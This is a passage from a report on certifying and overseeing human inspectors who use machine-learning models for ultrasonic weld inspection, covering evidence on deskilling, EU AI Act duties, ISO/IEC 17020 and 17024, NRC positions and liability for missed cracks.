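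Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of lost skill.

Critics have offered several other explanations. Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. The number rose mostly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take people from their waiting lists and may also have changed the mix of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent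 inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

The details give further reason for caution. The five women among the 19 doctors account for about two-thirds of the shortfall. The centre that had started highest had the largest drop, 12 points, but some decline there was likely by chance alone. The rate of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, did not change. In a later reply to critics, the researchers described the work as hypothesis-generating.

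The cause of the drop is also unclear, because the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without the software after it arrived. Surgeons or pilots who did a task on half their working days would hardly expect to forget it in three months. If the drop was real, a change in attention seems a more likely cause than a loss of knowledge. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused, and they cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less over the image when the software was on.

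A Norwegian trial found no such drop (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

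| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, on days between AI use |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after removal |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after removal |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Among the experienced doctors, three got better and three got worse. Pedersen and colleagues think both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian ones had stopped. The effect might then be a habit that fades once doctors stop using the software.

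However, the Norwegian result does not rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error allows a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial also lasted years, and the inexperienced doctors would have improved anyway in that time, which could have hidden some loss. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, cited by Pedersen and colleagues, in which unaided detection held steady after the software arrived.

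The Polish pattern is the more relevant one for inspection, because a plant that adopts a model will keep using it. An inspector might screen reactor heads with the model one week and read other welds without it the next. The comparison is closest for manual scanning, where the inspector moves the probe as the doctor moves the camera. It is weaker for an analyst reading a recording, who can go back over it.

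### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

The Polish doctors had decades of unaided practice. A trainee who starts with a model may not have developed any unaided skill, so a study of experienced people cannot show what will happen to trainees.

*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that trainees detected more adenomas with AI. This does not show that they became better doctors, and the review calls the effect on later unaided performance the priority question for research. The results for the inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists partly answer that question. Their detection rate rose by nearly eight percentage points with AI, but after the AI was removed, it was no higher than before they used it, after adjustment for differences between patients.

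A trial outside medicine had a similar result. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards on what they had learned, the assisted engineers averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted engineers did particularly badly at diagnosing errors in code. This is a concern for inspection, where the person's main contribution is to notice when the tool is wrong. But the test covered a single task, so it is weak evidence of what people learn over a year of supervised work.

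The same article also describes a group of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. They needed a refresher, but someone who had never learned the tasks would need the original training and might not know they lacked those skills.

A first certificate should show that the candidate can search a complete recording, and a renewal should show that the holder still can. BINDT's unaided practical examination partly tests this skill for a first certificate, but it is so small that a candidate with little practice in searching could pass it after brief coaching.

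### How good unaided inspection is now

Inspectors who use a model should be compared with real inspectors, not with an ideal one who misses nothing. *NDE Examiner Proficiency Challenges with Inservice Volumetric Exams* (Franklin, Siefert and Downs, 2026) describes EPRI's tests of people who inspect high-pressure steam pipes at gas and coal plants. In a well-controlled laboratory, only 47% passed the assessment on girth welds, the welds that join pipes end to end.

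They also describe failures in service. At a coal plant, an inspection of steam piping with walls about 15 cm thick found nothing. Two years later, inspectors found cracks more than 7 cm long in the middle of the wall, along with many others. The first technique could not have detected them, so better eyesight or more practice would not have helped. In another case, a plant reinspected a component a year after the previous inspection and found a 25 cm crack that had almost broken through the wall.

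Some of the weaknesses are in recording orientation rather than in reading echoes. In EPRI's records of about 350 pipe tees, 40% had discrepant readings, and inspectors had often mislabelled the direction of flow or confused north with south. A model would not correct these errors, so even if it found a crack, the plant could still repair the wrong side of the pipe.

The 47% is a pass rate and does not directly measure what share of flaws people found. Franklin and colleagues do not give the number tested, and they acknowledge that the tests have reached only a small fraction of practitioners. The figure also does not apply to nuclear inspectors, who have to pass a performance demonstration. Still, Franklin and colleagues are surely right that a company's own certificate does not guarantee proficiency.

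In nuclear plants, by contrast, inspectors get too little work to learn from. EPRI's *Nuclear Nondestructive Examination Workforce Study* (2024) surveyed 82 practitioners. Those employed by utilities worked all year, but contractors averaged slightly less than six months of nuclear inspection. Contractors made up almost 70% of the workforce in an earlier survey. Refuelling outages, which once lasted months, now take as little as two or three weeks and crowd into spring and autumn. Plants also examine fewer welds now because they concentrate on those that pose the greatest risk.

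Inspectors who learned when work was plentiful are leaving. About half the workforce was 45 or older in 2016, and retirements have since reduced its numbers. EPRI reports that "a mere handful of individuals" hold some specialised ultrasonic qualifications. A model could relieve the shortage by letting each analyst cover far more data. But newcomers, who already get little practice reading data, would get even less, just as the colleagues who could have taught them retire.

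### Practising and testing without the model

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". The remedies below are therefore reasonable proposals that have not been tested in trials.

The strongest case is for teaching manual reading first, because trainees would otherwise never acquire the skill. They could read complete recordings until they pass a test without the model, and only then begin to use it. Inspection companies are unusually well placed to do this because they can hide the model's flags on past scans and reuse them, whereas a doctor needs a patient to practise on. The recordings need flaws that someone has confirmed by other means, because trainees who treat the model's flags as the correct answers will learn to miss the same flaws the model misses.

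For people who already have the skill, the usual proposal is a quota of unaided work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter responding to the Polish study, recommends scheduled practice with the AI switched off, in routine work or in simulation. Nobody knows how much practice is enough. The Polish doctors were in effect already doing nearly half their colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate still fell.

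A quota also uses up part of the time the model saves. With the model, an analyst can read a reactor head with 78 penetrations in about five hours. Reading eight of the penetrations in full would add 12 hours, for a total of about 17, compared with 117 hours to read all 78 in full. Contractors could practice between outages, when many have no nuclear work, but someone would have to pay them.

The greater weakness of practising on plant data is that it contains almost no flaws. An analyst could read those eight penetrations every outage for years without finding out whether he or she would recognise a crack. Adding realistic virtual flaws to the data would give the analyst feedback, but no practice in handling a probe. EPRI also sees promise in simulators for manual scanning, which can immediately show users what they missed.

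Periodic examinations without the tool would show whether these measures work, but they would measure an individual's skill only roughly. Suppose an inspector must find 16 of 20 flaws to pass. Someone who finds 90% of flaws in the long run would pass 96% of the time, and someone who had slipped to 80% would still pass 63% of the time. The examination would catch a collapse in skill but often miss a smaller decline. Even the 1,443 colonoscopies in the Polish study were too few to show whether the drop was nearer two percentage points or ten.

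Companies should therefore track their inspectors' combined results from year to year. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately, and the same approach would suit inspection. Companies have to take the first measurement before they introduce the model, or they will have no baseline for later ones.

An examination could also miss a loss of attention. If that is what happened to the Polish doctors, they might have done well in an examination and still performed badly again at work the next morning. Seeding flaws in inspectors' ordinary unaided work would be a better test.

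### The case for letting the skill lapse

Inspectors could reasonably ask why they should keep practising a skill they no longer need if the model is always available and finds more flaws than people do. Van de Sande and colleagues prefer the term "skill reallocation" for what happens when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, and people practise that part less and give their attention to something else. A doctor who puts less effort into spotting polyps, for example, might put more into exposing every part of the bowel to the camera. They compare this to calculators and autopilot, and consider it harmful only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the tool is absent, degraded or misleading.

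Inspectors have already given up some knowledge. One ultrasonic inspector told EPRI that courses spent time on how to make a transducer, the part of a probe that produces the sound, though a typical examiner would never use this, and that the time would be better spent on the codes inspectors work to. Inspectors could also lose search skill, since strict screening doesn't use it. If the 47% pass rate is close to typical outside nuclear work, a good model might be much better than the skill it replaces.

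Recorded data strengthens the argument because a plant whose model fails can usually keep the recording and send it to someone who can read it, whereas a pilot whose autopilot fails must fly the aircraft at once. Sending the recording away causes a delay. It would be enough for some inspectors to keep the full skill, as long as there are more than a few of them and they aren't all busy in the same weeks of spring.

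The argument depends on the tool being better, which is hard to establish. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. Yet a trial at Zhou's own hospital showed no benefit, and the unit stopped using the software. In the centres that Budzyń and colleagues studied, AI seemed to help when examinations with and without it were compared over the same period (25.3% against 22.4%), but the doctors' detection rate had been higher than both before AI was introduced. Some of a tool's apparent advantage may come from people doing worse without it than they used to.

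Searching also draws on skills that inspectors still need when they use the tool. To dismiss a flag, an inspector has to know what an ordinary weld looks like, and inspectors have traditionally learned that by searching. Level 3 holders need the same knowledge to check labels for training data, judge a new version of the model and investigate changes in the number of flags. A plant that uses the model only for screening could reasonably let its analysts become slow at reading a full recording, but they and their successors should still be able to tell a crack from a weld bead without a flag.

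## What law, regulators and accreditation require

Few of the skills discussed so far are legal requirements. The rules that affect inspection with a machine-learning tool mostly apply to organisations: the tool's supplier, the company that uses it and the bodies that certify inspectors. Some of these rules are laws. Others are standards, which are voluntary unless a regulator, customer or accreditation body requires them, or guidance notes, which are not binding.

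### The EU's duty to support AI literacy

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law in every member state. It distinguishes a provider, which develops an AI system or has one developed and supplies it under its own name, from a deployer, which uses the system in its work. An inspection company that buys a crack-detection model is a deployer. Many summaries of the Act are out of date because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed it from 27 July 2026.

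Article 4 of the EU AI Act, on AI literacy, has applied since 2 February 2025 to providers and deployers of AI systems at every risk level. It originally required them to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The amended text requires them to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" and adds that they need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, describes this as softening a duty of result into a duty of effort.

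The EU reasoned that a strict duty didn't suit every company and particularly burdened small ones. The resulting rule is reasonable for an office that uses AI to draft letters, but weak for people who inspect reactor welds. An inspection company could probably comply by running a short course without checking whether anyone had learned from it. The measures must still take account of the staff's training and the context in which they will use the system, so giving inspectors the same course as office staff would be hard to defend.

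### Oversight by competent people

The Act demands more for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must supply such a system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
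- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or override its output
- interrupt it safely

The power to override is hard to apply fully in screening, because an inspector can reject a flag but cannot override the absence of one without seeing the data. A provider could solve this by keeping the full recording available, as at Ringhals. The inspector's power to decide not to use the model also has little practical effect unless the schedule allows time to read all the data.

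The AI Act's duty on automation bias is weaker than it looks, because providers only have to enable people to remain aware of the bias, and warnings seem to have little effect. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and discusses how difficult the awareness requirement is to enforce. A warning in the manual might satisfy the wording, but testing inspectors with planted errors would show much more about whether they catch the tool's mistakes.

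Article 26 requires the deployer, the company that uses a high-risk system, to assign its oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. This is the closest the Act comes to a competence requirement for inspectors. It doesn't define "necessary", but a Level 2 certificate alone would be weak evidence of competence, since the holder earned it without using a model. Authority matters as much as skill, because an inspector who suspects that the model is failing must be able to stop the analysis, even if this delays the plant's restart.

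Neither article applies yet. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by the laws in Annex I. A system already on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The model that Ringhals began using in 2025 could therefore remain exempt for years, even if it counts as high-risk.

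This exemption gives suppliers a reason to leave known weaknesses in old models unfixed, because improving a model may bring it under the full set of duties. Whether retraining alone counts as a significant design change is debatable.

### Which inspection tools count as high-risk

A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU laws, or a safety component of one, and that product must be assessed by an outside body. Software that marks suspicious places on breast X-rays would usually qualify, because it is itself a medical device. Software that reads ultrasonic data on an analyst's computer usually would not, because it isn't part of the vessel or pipe being inspected.

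A system can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists safety components used in operating critical infrastructure, such as gas or electricity supply, which could include a model that screens welds in a power station or a gas pipeline. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, under draft guidelines, such a system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and merely informative functions don't count. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

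The amended Article 6 treats a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, but excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as quality control. This weakens a supplier's potential argument that every inspection tool only provides information, since a person signs the report and someone else repairs the weld. When a screening model misses a crack, no inspector looks at that part of the data, so the plant and the supplier would be wise to treat the model as high-risk.

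| Tool | Likely status under the Act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model that screens welds in a power station or gas pipeline | High-risk, but arguable | Nobody looks for the cracks it leaves unflagged |
| Model that checks a completed reading of the same welds | Probably not high-risk | The Act exempts some systems that only improve finished human work, if the provider documents why |
| Model that sorts castings by surface appearance | Not high-risk | It affects quality but not safety |
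| Model that reads scans of aircraft parts | Probably outside the high-risk duties | Aviation has its own rules, and Annex III doesn't list it as critical infrastructure |
| Safety component in an inspection robot | Governed mainly by machinery law | The Omnibus moved machinery out of the Act's main regime |

The last change could leave a gap in competence requirements. By 2 August 2028, new machinery rules must reflect the Act's design requirements, including Article 14, and four other articles. These do not include Article 26, which contains the duty to choose competent overseers. The amendments to aviation law refer only to the design requirements. In both sectors, that duty will therefore have to come from the sector's own rules.

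A company can also change a tool's legal status by using it for a new purpose, such as screening with a model it bought to check finished readings. If the new purpose makes the system high-risk, the company becomes its provider under the Act and takes on all of a provider's duties. The original supplier must then give the company the model's known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that buyers must not turn the model into a high-risk system. Inspection companies should look for such a condition before they buy, since they could take on a provider's duties without getting this information.

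### What ISO/IEC 17020:2026 requires of inspection companies

ISO/IEC 17020 sets requirements for organisations that carry out inspections. It is voluntary, but an organisation must meet it to be accredited under it, and customers or regulators may demand that accreditation. The new edition came out on 27 March 2026 and organisations have three years to move to it, according to *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 transition arrangements* from UKAS, the British accreditation body. Quality Magazine's *Why Inspection Bodies Should Think Differently About Digital Evidence Under ISO/IEC 17020:2026* gives the deadline as 27 March 2029. In its *Technical Bulletin ISO IEC 17020 2026 transition* (2026), UKAS commits to assessing every accredited inspection body against the new edition from the start of 2028. Until then, an accredited organisation may still be working to the 2012 edition.

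The new edition of ISO/IEC 17020 names AI in two clauses, each time within a broader requirement, according to the clause-by-clause comparison in *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026) by NATA, the Australian accreditation body. Summaries of the edition can therefore differ on AI and still be fair. CITA's *New ISO 17020 Standard Introduced* (2026) reports that it introduces requirements for the use of AI. ANSI's *2026 Revision of ISO/IEC 17020* lists six key areas of change, none of them about AI, and A2LA, an American accreditation body, mentions software validation but not AI.

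| Clause | What the company must do | What this means for a model |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1.2 | Decide what competence staff need, including for professional judgement, then train, authorise and monitor them | The company must decide what its inspectors need to know about the model |
| 6.1.8 | Provide training that keeps pace with technology | A new tool or version may call for new training |
| 6.2.9 | Make sure that technology, such as AI, is suitable, secure and maintained | The company needs evidence that the model suits the components it inspects |
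| 7.2.5 | Cover in its procedures any activity where an inspector's judgement may rely on technology, and any results from AI | The procedure must explain how inspectors use the flags |
| 7.2.6 | Validate non-standard methods, including when they use technology | Adding a model to a standard method may require a trial |
| 7.5.1 | Validate its data systems, and authorise, document and validate software changes before using them | The company cannot put a retrained model straight into service |

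Clause 7.2.5 is the most useful of these clauses because it requires a company to state in writing where the inspector depends on the tool. But NATA's guide doesn't set a minimum POD, list what an inspector should know about a model, or require a test that includes flaws the tool has not flagged. The company decides what is enough, and an assessor then judges whether that decision is reasonable and whether the company follows its own rules. Although the clauses will help a good company, a careless one could write very little.

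Monitoring has a similar weakness. The company must have each inspector observed at work unless it has enough other evidence of competence. A supervisor who watches an inspector judge the tool's flags correctly for an hour does not learn whether that inspector would find a crack the tool missed. The inspector's results on seeded flaws could serve as the other evidence, and would probably be more informative than observation.

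ISO/IEC 17020 also doesn't apply to every inspection company. A2LA, for example, lists its non-destructive testing (NDT) programme under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing and calibration laboratories. A company accredited only as a laboratory doesn't have to follow the new clauses in ISO/IEC 17020.

International standards writers treat AI as critical whenever it affects any part of the work, from selecting what to examine to accepting the results, according to Quality Magazine's *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Conformity Assessment*. By that test, even a backup model is critical if it leads an inspector to change a report. This agrees with ENIQ's view that every use needs qualification.

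### What ISO/IEC 17024:2026 requires of certification bodies

ISO/IEC 17024 applies to bodies that certify people, including those that certify inspectors to ISO 9712. Like ISO/IEC 17020, it is voluntary, but a body that wants accreditation under it must comply. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, gives 1 April 2026 as the date of the new edition.

The new edition of ISO/IEC 17024 sets requirements for certification bodies that use AI, but not for inspectors who use it. Its new clause 6.5 is titled "Use of artificial intelligence (AI) in the certification process" (ISO, 2026). *The New ISO/IEC 17024 and the Future of Competence Certification of Persons* (Anastasopoulos, 2026) gives examples such as software that scores examinations or checks candidates' faces. Anastasopoulos concludes from the final draft that a certification body must identify each use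 of AI, have experts validate the output, keep people in charge and tell candidates. AI alone must not decide who receives a certificate. BINDT would have to meet these conditions if it used a model to mark examination papers, but the clause wouldn't require it to examine anyone on working with a model.

The standard's definitions are more helpful. ISO defines competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills "to achieve intended results", and the scope of a certificate as the specific jobs, roles or functions that the holder can perform competently. Anastasopoulos notes that certification schemes must still be based on an analysis of the job. If a certification body analysed the work of someone who screens reactor-head data today, it would find that a machine-learning model is part of that work. This is a good reason to add a test that uses a model, but no clause sets a deadline for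 doing so.

Accreditation bodies are now managing the transition to the new ISO/IEC 17024 requirements. IAS's *ISO IEC 17024 Transition Policy* (2026) advises certification bodies to compare their present systems with these requirements and update their documents. PJLA's *Update Notification #97* includes a declaration by the certification body that it has made the changes. PJLA will check the declaration at its next assessment, and a false one breaches the conditions of accreditation. A certification body can complete these steps without changing how it examines ultrasonic inspectors.

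### The NRC's position and the advisory documents

The NRC's regulations for American nuclear plants make Section XI of the ASME code compulsory, with some conditions. According to PNNL, the NRC anticipates increased use of AI in the activities it regulates. It has not banned machine-learning analysis, but in September 2025 was still asking whether the industry wanted NRC guidance. Under the existing rules, if a required inspection relies on a model, the procedure that includes the model must pass a performance demonstration, and a qualified person still evaluates the indications. A backup model needs no separate demonstration.

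Fully automated analysis doesn't fit these rules, which call for a qualified person to make the decision. The NRC is studying both assisted and fully automated analysis. Its *Public Meeting Schedule* (2026) lists presentations on commercial tools for "assisted data analysis" and on machine learning for automated analysis of ultrasonic data. For now, an American plant can plan for assisted analysis under the existing system but shouldn't count on permission to remove the inspector.

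The other recent documents are advisory or unfinished. ASNT has drafted a standard on the use of AI and machine learning in NDT, which it describes as setting a "systematic and principled" strategy for the field. It revised the draft and invited public comments until 19 October 2026. The draft is not binding, and even after publication the standard would bind a company only if a contract, a regulator or the company's own written practice adopted it. ASNT's current personnel standards, which employers use, date from 2023 and 2024.

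Lloyd's Register's guidance note covers the development, validation and use of AI in inspection. Lloyd's Register says the advice complements existing standards and does not replace any mandatory certification or qualification. A shipowner could write the note into a contract, but inspectors would still need any certificates the applicable rules require.

ISO/IEC 42105 gives guidance on human oversight of AI systems in organisations of every type. ISO (2025) issued it as a draft for comment in November 2025. It contains no requirements, so it will be advisory when finished. A European draft, CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, does contain requirements for human oversight. If the EU adopts it as a harmonised standard, suppliers could follow it to show that they meet the matching parts of the AI Act. It is aimed mainly at organisations that supply AI systems, so the most detailed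 rules on oversight may cover screens and controls at length but include little about the inspector who uses them.

### Who answers for a missed crack

Suppose a power station in the EU uses a model to screen its reactor head after the AI Act's high-risk duties have taken effect. The developer retrains the model so that it stops flagging a harmless echo at the ends of the tubes. The supplier sells the new version, and the inspection company installs it without asking for a new qualification. The company's Level 3 approves the change after a quick check on old recordings that contain no cracks near the tube ends. A certified Level 2 inspector then judges every flag correctly and signs the report, but the model did not flag a crack near the end of one tube, and that tube leaks two years later.

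The developer created the blind spot and was best placed to find it. It knew where the new version would flag less, so it should have tested the model on cracks in those places and told the supplier the results. If the two are separate companies, the Act requires a written agreement on the information and help the supplier needs to meet its duties.

The supplier is responsible for what it tells customers about a new version of its model. If it announces "fewer false calls", it must also warn them that the same change may hide cracks, because the people overseeing the model need to understand its limits. If the supplier warned that the new version was untested near the tube ends, much of the responsibility passes to the company that used it there anyway.

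In this case, the inspection company bears the largest share of the responsibility. It chose to use the new version, could have tested it first, and was paid for a qualified inspection that it didn't deliver. ISO/IEC 17020 makes the legal entity responsible for all its inspection activities, and clause 7.5.1 required the company to validate the change, so it can't excuse itself by blaming the software supplier.

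The requirements are less clear if the supplier runs the model on its own servers and returns only a list of places to look at, because this begins to resemble subcontracting part of the inspection. ISO/IEC 17020 allows subcontracting only in exceptional circumstances. The inspection company must give its client a chance to object, and it remains responsible for the results. It would be sensible to apply the same conditions when a remote model's output determines which data anyone reads.

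The Level 3 is accountable for having approved the change after a test that included no cracks near the tube ends. But if the Level 3 asked for a new qualification and a manager refused because the outage was running late, the manager is accountable.

The certification body bears little responsibility for the missed crack. It certified that the inspector could recognise a crack without help, but the model did not flag this one and the inspector never saw it. The certificate would be more relevant if the model had flagged the crack and the inspector had dismissed it, although a single mistake would still be weak evidence about the inspector's skill.

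The inspector signed the report, and ISO/IEC 17020 requires the report to be traceable to whoever performed the inspection. Traceability helps investigators find out what happened, but it doesn't establish fault. Blaming the inspector would be unfair, because the inspector couldn't see the crack or tell from the flags that the model had missed it.

The inspector knew most of the data would go unread, and arguably should have refused to sign if there was a warning sign, such as the wrong version number or a long run of tubes without the usual flags. Without such a sign, the inspector had no more reason to doubt a supposedly qualified model than to doubt a calibrated probe. The supplier, the company and the qualification body held the evidence about the model.

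Article 26 suggests a good test of when it is fair to blame an inspector, though the EU wrote it for a different purpose. The test is whether the inspector had the competence to find the crack, the authority to stop the work, and enough support, including time. If the procedure had required the inspector to read all the data but the company had allowed only enough time for screening, the inspector would have been formally responsible for work that nobody could have done. The company should be held responsible in that case because it set the schedule.

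A properly qualified model still misses some cracks, and the plant accepted that risk when it accepted the model. A missed crack may be nobody's fault, but someone must still pay for the damage. The new ISO/IEC 17020 requires inspection companies to analyse their risks and hold enough insurance or reserves to cover the liabilities. A company that starts screening with a model should therefore tell its insurer, since one error in the model can affect every plant where the company uses it.

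Once the company discovers the miss, it must assess the effect on earlier results and notify its clients where necessary. It can find the places to reread by comparing the old and new versions, as described earlier.

When inspectors use machine-learning tools, the reports they sign should also record which data they read themselves. ISO/IEC 17020 requires a report to include details such as the date, the item, the results and a signature, but not which data a person read. If the report also gave the model's version and stated that the inspector read only the flagged regions, the plant's owner would know exactly what the signature covers.

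## How far competence requirements should extend

Laws and accreditation rules mostly let inspection companies decide how much competence is enough. Examining everyone involved with a model would waste money, but giving reactor inspectors only a half-hour briefing would be reckless. Companies and certification schemes therefore have to decide which tasks need proof of competence, who must provide it, and what form it should take.

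### Scaling demands to consequence and difficulty

European nuclear plants already require more evidence for some inspections than for others. Under ENIQ's Recommended Practice 8, *Qualification Levels and Approaches* (2025), the plant's licensee assigns each inspection a qualification level, a number that reflects how much assurance the inspection must provide. The level depends mainly on how important the component is to safety and how much the plant relies on the inspection to show that the component is sound. A crack inspection that is the plant's only safeguard needs a higher level than one backed up by continuous monitoring. ENIQ considers three levels practical.

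The qualification body then decides what evidence to require for that level, and asks for more if the technique is new or the weld is hard to inspect. At the highest level, it may want replicas of the component with realistic flaws. At a low level, flat plates with machined notches may be enough, or just a short statement based on existing evidence. Keeping the two decisions separate is sensible because it prevents a plant from lowering the level merely because an inspection is difficult to qualify.

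A machine-learning model is new enough to justify extra evidence at any level. But ENIQ's factors don't directly cover how much of the inspector's reading the model replaces. Two inspections of the same weld could have the same level even if an inspector reads all the data in one and only the flagged data in the other. A competence scheme should also account for whether anyone reads the unflagged data.

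The level determines how much proof the plant needs, but ENIQ expects the same diligence from inspectors at every level. In its general methodology, ENIQ also doesn't expect plants to qualify every routine inspection. It recommends a "job specific" addition to the certificate for inspections that demand more than a general certificate covers, and screening with a model fits that description well.

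### Instruments that need no certified user

The aerospace industry lets some people inspect parts without a certificate. Under the European standard EN 4179, ASD-STAN's *Aerospace series Qualification and approval of personnel for nondestructive testing* (2020), a Level 3 can exempt people who use certain direct-readout instruments. GlobalSpec lists the same exemption in the American equivalent, NAS 410.

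A basic ultrasonic thickness gauge is a typical example. The user holds it against the metal and reads a number. A draft revision of the European standard, CEN's *prEN 4179* (2025), also counts instruments that show only a "go/no-go" result. They must take no special skill to set up and must give a valid measurement without the user adjusting anything, such as the gain.

A model that returns only "flaw" or "no flaw" could meet this definition. Suppose a robot on a production line holds each casting in the same position in front of a fixed probe. The operator has nothing to adjust and never sees an echo, so learning to interpret echoes would not help them find more flaws. The operator can also check the system at the start of each shift with a casting that contains a known flaw.

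But a model is harder to check than a gauge. Someone who tests a gauge on steel 5 mm and 10 mm thick has good reason to trust it at 7 mm. Cracks don't vary along a single scale, so a model that flags two may miss a third that looks different. A gauge that loses contact with the metal usually gives no reading, whereas a model may output "no flaw" when the probe has crossed a dry patch. If a technician has to set the gain, as in most weld inspections, the system doesn't meet the draft's definition.

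The draft doesn't settle how far competence requirements should extend. It exempts users of go/no-go instruments, but its scope includes people who "operate automatic interpretation or evaluation systems", whom the 2020 scope did not mention. A more useful clause, on partly or fully automated equipment, requires a Level 3 to decide which parts of the inspection need specific NDT knowledge and skills. Anyone who does one of those parts must have a certificate.

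This approach avoids the question of whether a model is a kind of gauge. On the casting line, the operator might need no certificate, but the person who sets up the probe would. In field inspection of welds, almost every task would require a certificate. The exemption should name the model's version, so that it lapses when the software changes. The main weakness of this approach is that it relies on the Level 3's judgement, and the draft doesn't require a Level 3 to know anything about machine learning.

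### People other than the inspector

The ship classification society Bureau Veritas lists twelve roles in developing and using a model in its *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), from supplying data to maintaining the finished system. It recommends documenting each role's responsibilities, qualifications and conflicts of interest. It sets no examination, and its sample qualification for a data supplier is only "familiarity with maritime sensor systems, operational domain, and data risks". The list doesn't include the buyer or the engineer who acts on the results, though both can affect safety.

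Level 3s should be the first to prove that they understand machine-learning models, because one Level 3 may approve a procedure that dozens of inspectors follow. EN 4179 does not cover researchers who develop new technology, on the understanding that a certified Level 3 will approve it before use. That approval is a reasonable safeguard for a new probe, but a Level 3 who has studied only ultrasonics is ill-prepared to question a supplier about training data.

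People who label training data can do more damage than an individual inspector, because their mistakes may affect every weld the model assesses. Bureau Veritas recommends that they have expertise in the relevant field and that others check their labels. For weld data, that expertise could mean Level 2 certification. But certified inspectors can share a mistaken belief, as at Palisades, so requiring evidence for the labels as well would be better. For example, a supplier could state how many of the labelled cracks were confirmed by cutting the metal open.

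**Technicians who set up the equipment** should have to qualify, as well as data analysts, when an inspection uses a machine-learning model. For automated inspections, ENIQ suggests that it may be enough to qualify certain members of the team, such as the analysts. That makes sense if an analyst would notice a poor recording, but it is riskier with a model because the model's output may not show a setup error.

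**Buyers and managers** don't need an examination, but the company should limit what they can decide alone. A Level 3 should have to approve any model before the company buys it. EN 4179 doesn't cover supervisors with purely administrative authority, yet a manager who cuts the inspection schedule limits how carefully inspectors can read the data. The written procedure should set a minimum reading time, state who may change the threshold, and prevent managers from overruling an inspector who stops the analysis. Bureau Veritas recommends monitoring how much operators rely on the model, and suggests that supervisors learn everything operators learn, plus how to monitor the system and deal with automation bias.

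**Engineers who act on the results** use the size of a crack to decide whether to repair it and how soon to inspect it again. They need to know the likely error in a size measured by the model, the smallest flaw the inspection finds reliably, and which data no person read, but they don't need to interpret echoes. An engineer who takes "no indications" to mean "no cracks" could schedule the next inspection too late, even if everyone else did their job properly.

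### Five forms a requirement could take

Kinsey reports that ASNT is considering whether to add questions on AI to its present examinations or create new certificates for roles built around AI, such as supervising automated inspection. Schemes could also add an endorsement to existing certificates, leave authorisation to the employer, or qualify the person and the tool together.

| Form | What it tests | Cost | Does it carry over to another tool? | How fast it ages |
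|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions in existing examinations | General knowledge of models | Low | Yes, if the questions don't concern one product | Slowly |
| Endorsement on an existing certificate | Practical skill in a particular use, such as screening | Moderate | Mostly, if it is for a use and not a product | Moderately |
| Separate certificate for supervisors | Monitoring, handling updates and knowing when to stop | High | Mostly | Moderately |
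| Employer authorisation | Whatever the employer chooses | Low | No | Quickly, but it is easy to renew |
| Qualification of person and tool together | How many flaws the pair reports | Very high | No | As soon as the tool changes |

Exam questions on machine learning are easy to add, but candidates can ignore them. If a certification body replaced 4 of the 40 questions in BINDT's general paper with questions on models, a candidate could get all four wrong and still score 90%, well above the 70% pass mark. The new questions therefore need their own pass mark. They should also cover only general principles, because certification standards are updated years apart, while a model may change within months.

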